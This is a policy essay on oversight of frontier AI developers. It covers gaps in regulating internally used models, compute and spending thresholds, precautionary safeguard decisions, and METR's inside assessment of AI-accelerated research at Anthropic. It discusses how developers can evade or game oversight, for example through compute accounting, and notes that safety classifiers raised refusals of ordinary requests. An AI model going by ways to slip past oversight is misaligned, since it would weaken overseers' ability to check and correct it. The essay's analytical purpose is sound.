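Most of these powers are easier to use once a company has released a model. In an analysis from January 2026, before the FRONTIER Act, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how the EU's rules, the two state laws and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act cover models that companies use only internally.

One gap is unclear coverage of models used only inside a company. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a company is supposed to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. The Risk Evaluation Act would require every covered developer to hand over materials on request, but the release ban that backs this up applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could refuse for years without triggering the ban if it never released the model. The EU's wording is broader.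 Kwon and Casper read it as covering most internal models, since companies usually build them into working systems "for own use", and they think the exemption for scientific research is too narrow to cover commercial model development. Their reading is untested.

Fixed compliance dates create another gap. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, though no single change was large enough to trigger a report under the company's own criteria. The next quarterly summary might mention the difference, but without the underlying data. The EU's Code does better because it links new assessments to events, such as giving a model more tools or more computing power. However, the company decides whether those events have "materially undermined" its earlier case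 for safety.

The remaining gap is that the regulator doesn't know which models exist. An authority that can demand code and weights still has to know which model to ask about, and it may need to know how a company trained a model before it can tell whether the law applies. Users, journalists and competitors may notice a problem with a released model, but not with an internal one. Under the EU's Code, a company must submit its detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mainly get the company's general safety framework, and then a report if something goes badly wrong.

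This problem is probably less severe for the best-known companies than for a developer nobody is watching. European and American officials know that OpenAI trains frontier models, and an authority with strong enough powers could ask for a list of those models. The authority would still have to trust that the list was complete and, like outside evaluators, would need to know which logs to ask for.

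The FRONTIER Act would narrow all three gaps without closing them. Verifiers would have to assess risks from the largest developers' internal use of models as well as from released models, and emergency orders could cover internal use too. Verification would be continuous, and the Under Secretary would write the criteria for a "substantial modification" to a model. But the bill defines such a modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, and "deploy" means making the model available to others, so daily retraining of an internal model might not count. The bill's register would list companies but not their models, so the government would still rely on verifiers to find out which models companies were using internally.

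Kwon and Casper describe several possible remedies. A law could apply to any model that does important work for the company, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards, whether or not the company calls it research. Companies could keep continuous records of changes and tests for officials to inspect, and could include the underlying data in their quarterly reports. Each remedy would give officials more to read, and they would need the expertise to understand it.

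### Two precedents, in medicine and aviation

Drug regulation shows what an authority can do with raw evidence. Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) detailed trial plans and results before and during testing, and they can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it. The FDA also receives data on individual patients, so its statisticians can redo a company's analysis and look for patients the company left out or misclassified.

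For AI, the equivalent would be the full transcripts of a capability test, along with the score. With those and the test's code, an official could have spotted the variable name that revealed part of the answer in OpenAI's protein test. The FDA also differs from most AI authorities in placing the burden of proof on the company, which must convince the agency that its drug is safe and effective. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify stopping a model.

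The comparison is limited because a drug's chemical formula stays the same after its trial, while a developer can retrain a model the week after its evaluation. The FDA also relies on decades of experience with trial methods that most specialists accept. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so two competent agencies could examine the same transcripts and reach different conclusions.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that an authority can have strong powers and still fail to see the evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could refuse to certify the aircraft, but it let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. During development, Boeing expanded the role of MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA staff responsible for pilot training didn't learn about an important part of this change until after the first crash, in October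 2018. That crash and a second one in March 2019 killed 346 people. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the agency about the software.

Brundage and colleagues draw a lesson about self-certification from the case, and it also shows that legal power alone may not be enough. The FAA had that power throughout, but the people making an important decision didn't know which question to ask. An AI authority that received a quarterly summary and lacked the staff to question it would be in a similar position, with less information than the FAA had.

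The FRONTIER Act also delegates much of the examination, but to organisations that must show they are independent of the AI industry. This is better than using the manufacturer's employees. However, developers would hire their own verifiers, so the Under Secretary would need enough experts to recognise when a verifier is too lenient.

### Objections to a government verdict

The most practical objection is that governments don't have enough qualified staff. The US centre's budget falls far short of what IFP thinks it needs for its assigned work, and the EU AI Office has turned to METR for technical help. The FRONTIER Act could make the shortage worse by giving a lot of work to an agency that doesn't exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. Within 180 days, that official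 would have to write rules on frameworks, the licensing of verifiers and modifications to models.

Supporters can reply that an authority doesn't need to repeat every test. It can hire specialists for particular questions and make a company's own experts explain their results. The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers from knowingly making false statements in their public reports on new models, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. That would make a misleading explanation expensive, but only if someone discovered it. The specialists would come from the same few dozen organisations that the companies want to hire.

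Another worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology raised this worry, along with the regulatory moats that Ferguson warns about. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast. A careful company might sincerely want its rivals to face the same checks, so OpenAI's support doesn't mean the bill is weak. But a company might also like the bill because it would replace three state laws with a single federal one.

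The bill has some protections against capture. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding, and the government would have to revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence. It would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report every year on the verifiers' independence. These protections mostly concern the verifiers, and the bill does less to stop the Under Secretary's staff from growing close to the companies or hoping to work for them later.

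Leaks are a more serious danger if a government collects evidence from every leading company in one place, because a thief could find several companies' trade secrets and instructions for defeating their safeguards. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have legitimate concerns about security breaches and about transparency laws that could make their files public, but reply that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle comparable secrets. An authority also doesn't have to copy everything. Nuclear inspectors work at the plants they inspect, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to read sensitive material on the premises without removing it. On-site inspection would protect weights and transcripts well, though officials would still need somewhere secure to keep their reports.

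Political control of the verdict is harder to guard against. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and decide on emergency orders, and the president can fire the Secretary at will. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An official in his administration who concluded that a leading American model was too dangerous to use would be contradicting the president. A different administration might exaggerate a risk to punish a company it disliked.

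The FRONTIER Act deals much better with the second danger. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for an order, justify it at a hearing if the company asked for one, and lift it once the risk had passed. The company could go to court, and Congress would receive every order. These checks apply only when the Secretary acts. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only "for consideration" of an order, and the Secretary could decide to do nothing. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds.

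Supporters of a public authority can answer that developers are under pressure too, and that voters can at least punish a government for ignoring a warning, though only if they find out about it. Having more than one authority is another safeguard. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports and sue companies that broke its reporting rules, although they couldn't issue emergency orders. Trahan's revised version would also leave stricter state laws in place. The European Commission can reach its own view of any model sold in Europe, regardless of what the US government concludes.

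## The case for rules based on facts visible from outside

Even a government with strong legal powers has to understand a developer's evidence before it can dispute whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Some lawyers and policy researchers would base rules on something easier to check than whether a model has a dangerous ability. In their proposals, a company takes on extra duties once it uses a certain amount of computing power or spends a certain amount of money, or it has those duties by default until it proves that they aren't needed for its model.

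Rules based on facts visible from outside determine which companies have to investigate whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, and which safeguards apply while the answer is unknown. Nobody can use these rules to find the answer itself.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives a good reason not to tie a developer's duties to what its models can do. If a law applies only to models with known dangerous abilities, a developer has an incentive not to look for them. A company can't escape a rule based on compute or spending by running fewer tests.

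### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26.

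*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the appeal of rules based on training compute. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute is fairly easy to define and measure. The largest training runs also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a compute rule automatically exempts small developers.

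Compute also gives regulators early warning, because companies plan how much they will use before training starts. In the EU, they may therefore have to notify the Commission before a model is finished. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could use compute to predict roughly how capable the next model will be.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the usual estimate for a large language model of standard design:

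operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token, and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

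That is 10% below the EU line. But the Commission wants developers to count more than this formula covers. For example, if another model (a "teacher") generated some of the training text, the developer should count the operations used to generate it, along with those used for any generated text the developer discarded. Operations used to generate publicly available text are exempt, and the teacher's training never counts. The table shows how much these rules change the total for the same 100-billion-parameter model, assuming a teacher with a trillion parameters that uses two operations per parameter for each token it generates.

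| Case | Operations that count | EU line of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens written by people | 9 × 10^24 | Under |
| 17 trillion tokens written by people | 1.02 × 10^25 | Over |
| 15 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of them by a private teacher | 1.1 × 10^25 | Over |
| The same, but the teacher's text is public | 9 × 10^24 | Under |
| The teacher wrote 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept 1 trillion | 2.9 × 10^25 | Over |
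| 15 trillion tokens written by people, and the finished model reasons 1,000 times longer per answer | 9 × 10^24 | Under |

An outsider looking at the finished model couldn't tell most of these cases apart. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some ways of counting would let developers "game the system" by leaving out large parts of their work, such as discarded branches of development. The paper would also count the training of teacher models and cites an earlier Commission document in support, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude that training.

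The last row is the most troubling for capability thresholds. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have built models that do better on many tasks when they spend longer reasoning. Astra needed 29 hours to break its first browser. With a one-minute limit, it would have looked far less dangerous, but its training compute would have been the same.

### How well compute has tracked ability

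o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a rule with that line would have missed it.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's August 2025 flagship, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the later stages of training. New methods for those later stages then let them cut pre-training by about a factor of ten without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while spending on later training stays at $2 million.

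These are rough estimates, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned to scale up the new methods. But even a temporary reversal is a problem for a fixed compute threshold. If a legislator had set one just below GPT-4.5 to cover its successors, GPT-5 could have fallen below it.

Compute thresholds also cover more models every year. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to pass 10^26, and projects that about 30 models will have passed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The EU's threshold is 10^25. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi had earlier reported in *EU countries will soon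 be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, a position they had held since at least summer 2025.

The Commission can change the number without a new law. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would prefer Congress to commission a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it over time. Such a definition would fit the risks better, but officials would again have to judge capabilities before they knew whom the rules covered.

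*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises against using compute alone, but says it may work best as an inexpensive first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. This is a sensible compromise, though someone would still have to examine the developers that the filter selects.

### Whether outsiders can measure compute

Compute solves the problem of inside evidence only if outsiders can check it without the developer's figures, which they can do only roughly. The Commission's other method of estimating compute multiplies four numbers: how many chips the developer used, how many seconds they ran, how fast each chip can run, and what share of that speed the developer achieved. Chip makers publish the speed. The other three numbers are in the developer's records, and outsiders can see them only if the developer publishes them.

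Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has in total, but only roughly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because Epoch AI doesn't know how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, cloud customers and other products.

An outsider who knew the exact total would still learn little about any one model. At the chip speed and 50% utilisation in the Commission's examples, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days. That many chips is 1% of the low estimate for Google DeepMind. An outsider can therefore be confident that the company can train models above the EU line, but can't tell how many it has trained or which ones are close to the line.

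In practice, the EU relies on developers to report themselves. They may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether the rule covered them and compliance was poor. They suggest that operators of computing facilities might be able to verify compute. A cloud company could do that for a developer that rents its chips, but Google runs its own facilities, so it would be verifying its own report.

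Bommasani and colleagues also argue that outsiders may find it easier to reproduce a model's test results than to check its training compute. I think that is right for a released model with ordinary safeguards. For an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, outsiders usually can't verify either the test results or the compute.

### The size or spending of the company

Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5 also suggest that a rule could use a company's total spending on research computing as its trigger. OpenAI's spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025 as its models became more capable, while the compute for its final training run probably fell.

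Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a rule of this kind, which might, for example, cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The leading companies change more slowly than their models do, so legislators would need to update the rule less often. It could also cover risks that don't belong to any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method or two models that are dangerous only in combination. Nobody would have to decide when a retrained system becomes a new model, which is difficult if a company retrains it every day.

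Spending isn't fully visible from outside either, but ordinary auditors can check a company's accounts, whereas only a few dozen organisations can assess a frontier model. Outsiders can also be far off in estimating spending and still be right about whether it exceeds a threshold. If OpenAI's true figure for 2025 had been half of the projected $9 billion, it would still have been far above $1 billion.

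A company might try to evade the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such evasion would be obvious because there are so few developers.

The objection that small companies can build dangerous models is harder to answer. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a hugely influential model. They also warn that ordinary size measures could miss important AI companies with few employees and catch large firms that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI research spending would exclude most of the firms that are just experimenting, but it would still miss a dangerous model that was cheap to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread well behind the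 frontier, and they have no very good answer to that.

SB 53 combines a compute trigger with a revenue trigger. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. This spares small companies, but a developer with a powerful model and few customers, such as one that keeps its best model for internal use, could also stay below the revenue threshold.

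### Reversing the burden of proof

Under both kinds of trigger, a developer can be covered by a law without having to protect a particular model. A third approach avoids this by requiring the safeguards until the developer shows that they aren't necessary. Drug regulation similarly puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

The EU has a limited version of this approach. Once the computation used to train a model passes 10^25 operations, the Commission presumes that the model is among the most advanced, and the developer must provide evidence if it disagrees. The Commission strongly advises developers to include details such as the model's architecture, its number of parameters and how they prepared the training data. Developers often keep these details secret, but they have a reason to disclose them if they want to contest the presumption. The duties that follow from the presumption continue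 while the Commission considers the developer's argument. A developer also can't avoid these duties by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

But the developer has to prove only that its model is not among the most advanced, and doesn't have to prove that it can't, for example, help a novice make a weapon. If it fails, it has to assess and reduce the risks, but it still largely defines its own capability thresholds. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, claims that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. That is too strong for the EU, where developers have to mitigate systemic risks, but a full reversal of the burden of proof would add a requirement that safety practices be adequate.

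A full reversal would have an important advantage over an ordinary capability threshold, because a company that tested too little couldn't show that its model was below the threshold, and the safeguards would stay. But someone would have to decide how much evidence is enough. A demanding regulator could keep the safeguards in place indefinitely, since no set of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability, while a lenient one might accept a few reassuring scores. The regulator would therefore still need expertise, but a shortage of it would delay removing safeguards instead of introducing them.

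### The precautionary determinations of 2025

Two developers applied part of this idea to themselves in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, the stronger set it had prepared for models that could help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this. But its policy at the time required it to treat a model as having reached the threshold unless it could show otherwise, and it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models.

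In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same for GPT-5 in August. Under an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 only "medium" for these risks. GPT-5 therefore got stronger safeguards than GPT-4.5 even though it probably took less compute to train, which counts against relying on compute alone.

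These decisions show that a company can act before the evidence is conclusive and still release its product. The safeguards had drawbacks, however. Anthropic used classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. In research it published earlier in 2025, a version of these classifiers increased the computation needed to run a model by 23.7% and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. This increase in refusals is small on average, but it can fall heavily on biologists with legitimate questions. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, and such controls can slow its own researchers.

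Precaution can also leave open whether the model has reached the threshold. A company that already has safeguards in place has less reason to pay for a large trial with novices, which might show that the safeguards are unnecessary. In September 2026, OpenAI was still treating Astra as High in biology on a precautionary basis, fourteen months after doing the same with ChatGPT Agent.

Both companies reversed the burden of proof only internally. They chose the tests and decided that the results were not reassuring enough, and no outsider could have overruled them if they had decided otherwise. They also gave up fairly little by being cautious, because they could add filters and keep selling the model. Halting development would have meant giving up much more, and Anthropic dropped its promise to do that nine months after it released Claude Opus 4.

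## Whether inside access changes the answer

Letting evaluators into a company, or giving officials the power to demand its records, takes money, time and scarce expertise. Access is most clearly worthwhile when people who see the internal evidence disagree with the company, or with outsiders who have only public documents, about whether a system has reached a threshold. If everyone would agree anyway, access might still reassure people, but it wouldn't correct any mistakes.

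A proper test would need the company, visitors with inside access and outsiders to judge the same threshold at about the same time. The closest case so far is Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research in the second half of 2026. Anthropic published its judgement in August, METR's staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, and several commentators formed a view from public information.

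### Anthropic's thresholds for AI-driven research

A model that speeds up AI research helps build its own successor, which may then speed up research further. Each round leaves less time to prepare safeguards. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that the rate of acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

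In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic set a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, summarises its two conditions. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model meets the threshold when:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to AI research.
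2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic also has an early warning threshold for automated research, which, as the name suggests, is meant to come before the serious danger.

The main threshold includes a number, which makes it more precise than a promise to act when a model "significantly" helps a novice. But the company still has to decide what counts as overall capabilities, which earlier period to use for comparison, and how much AI help counts as "much".

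### The August risk report, in public and in private

Anthropic reported in August that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. The company thought AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR also read a private version of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

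In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

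METR's two conclusions are compatible, because an early warning threshold is meant to be reached while a company's models are still fairly safe.

METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had privately found it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two. People who had read the private report reached similar conclusions whether or not they worked for the company, while readers of the public version had a different impression.

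Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since "not yet by a factor of 2" is a fair summary if the best estimate is below two and probably too high. But the sentence would fit a speed-up of either 1.3 or 1.97, and a reader could not tell which it was. A company at 1.3 probably has some time to prepare before it reaches the threshold, which a company at 1.97 may cross before its next report.

Reading more carefully would not have helped much. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi worked through Anthropic's 186-page report and praised the company for volunteering a lot of new information, some of it alarming. His approval depended on presuming that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which an outsider cannot check.

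METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the equivalent section of its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

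That criticism left open whether the conclusion was wrong. To find out, METR needed better evidence than a staff survey.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the project. It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small news site.

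The evaluators also saw results for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones by codename. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September, and Model 4 in September–October.

METR's central conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this estimate very uncertain and thought the real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

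#### How the rate was calculated

The measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The speed-up is the rate at which Anthropic's scores have grown since October 2025, divided by the rate before then. METR estimates the speed-up at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's best score rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period. At 1.9 times that rate, it would rise by 19 points in the following year:

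19 points per year ÷ 10 points per year = 1.9

At the old rate, those 19 points, gained in a single year, would have taken almost 23 months. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of 18 to 34 months. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a similar comparison from METR, which wrote that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

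The result also depends on how the analyst sets up the calculation. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The index could mislead in either direction. It measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. But METR warns, according to Infobae, that the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

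#### Why METR credits AI with most of the speed-up

A company's models can improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. The company might increase its training compute more quickly, hire more researchers, or have a run of good ideas.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in progress. Compute may well have kept growing, but growth at the old pace can't explain why progress sped up. METR also thought that AI's contribution had increased over time, and that other factors had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but described that number as substantially uncertain.

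The speed-up of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. If METR's guess is right, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate, and other changes would account for the rest.

Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants. They told METR that most of the progress comes from AI-assisted work rather than fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in its conclusion that none would stop progress.

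#### Why staff estimates of 12-fold productivity count for little

The most dramatic number in the assessment comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and is among the most weakly supported. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

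METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People put little effort into them, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. Suppose AI makes half the work on a project 12 times as fast and does nothing for the other half, such as waiting for a training run to finish. The project takes 54% as long, so the speed-up is only about 1.8. Staff could sincerely report enormous gains on the tasks they give to AI while the company's pace roughly doubles.

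An earlier Anthropic figure, a fourfold gain in employee productivity, had met similar doubts. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined what that gain would mean if taken literally. On one straightforward reading, AI would help Anthropic as much as having each technical employee do four hours of work in every hour without AI, including meetings and thinking. The post described a gain of that size as very unlikely.

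### What released models show on their own

Outsiders can calculate a trend from released models, and they had noticed an unusual jump in capability before METR published. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines this jump, which came when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, and considers whether it might be temporary or exaggerated. One possibility was that Anthropic had used more computing power than the trend would predict. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of larger models, in which case progress might slow again once compute returned to trend. The analysis could not settle this because there were no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

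The clearest example of inside access changing a conclusion is METR's use of Anthropic's compute data. With that data, METR was confident enough to reject faster compute growth as the cause of the acceleration. An outsider looking at the same jump had to leave that explanation, the most obvious alternative, open.

Access also helped to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace. Take the invented index again, with an old rate of 10 points a year. If the score gains 19 points in a year, the company may have sped up to 19 points a year, or it may have made one leap of 9 points and otherwise continued at the old rate. The average for the year is the same in both cases, but the next year should bring about 19 points if the faster pace has lasted and about 10 if there was only one leap.

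Only later models can show which interpretation is right, and here the later models were available only inside the company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a leap at Mythos and no other change in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

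The unreleased models have a much smaller effect on the estimate itself. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is well within the confidence interval, but it brings the estimate close to two, the number in the threshold.

Some of the advantage is temporary. If Anthropic releases these models or their successors, outsiders will be able to benchmark them and see whether the pace has held, but they will still need the company's records to explain it.

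### Whether the evidence changed anyone's mind

One way to judge the value of access is to compare people's expectations with their later conclusions. thezvi writes that METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate was well above that.

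But thezvi concludes from their surprise that people who revised their views in November had perhaps given too little weight to Anthropic's own statements. Six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, so the public already had most of the information.

People who discounted Anthropic's claims had some reason to be cautious. The company had previously published productivity figures that outside researchers found hard to believe, and METR had found its February reasoning inadequate. A company that sells AI may also gain from making its models sound powerful. When METR used internal data and reached a number similar to Anthropic's, these skeptics had a reason to take the company's claims more seriously. Inside access can therefore be valuable even when the evaluator ends up agreeing with the company.

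It did not persuade everyone. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate how well AI does real research. He relies mainly on internal data from OpenAI and Google, and says he uses little from Anthropic because it has not released data as detailed or as good. According to Naam, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's benchmark would predict.

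OpenAI's own figures offer some support for both sides. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. But success varied widely by type of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run to 35% on launching one and 25% on writing code for the systems that run finished models.

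These numbers support the caveat that an index of well-specified tasks may overstate progress on other tasks. This matters for Anthropic's threshold, which refers to "overall" capabilities. The numbers don't refute METR's estimate, which concerns a different company and measure.

### Whether the disagreement is about the facts

Anthropic accepted much of what METR found. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". A month later, Byrne (2026), the chair of a British parliamentary committee, noted in a letter to the company, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that Anthropic had said it broadly agreed with METR and had called the findings serious.

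Even so, Anthropic had not declared the main threshold crossed when METR published its report. That week, Anthropic said in the registration document for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's public report alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had probably met it already.

Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report, and she was giving her own opinion, not METR's. Yet she reached a firmer conclusion about this threshold than Anthropic, which had all the evidence. This suggests that the remaining disagreement is largely about what the threshold means. Anyone could compare METR's published estimate with the policy.

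Small differences in definition are enough to change the result. The first three figures below are published estimates, and the last three are illustrative calculations based on METR's figure of 1.9.

| How to measure the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
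| If the fastest earlier rate was 20% above METR's baseline | 1.6 |
| If AI had already raised METR's baseline by 10% | 2.1 |
| Counting only the 80% of the speed-up that METR credits to AI | 1.7 |

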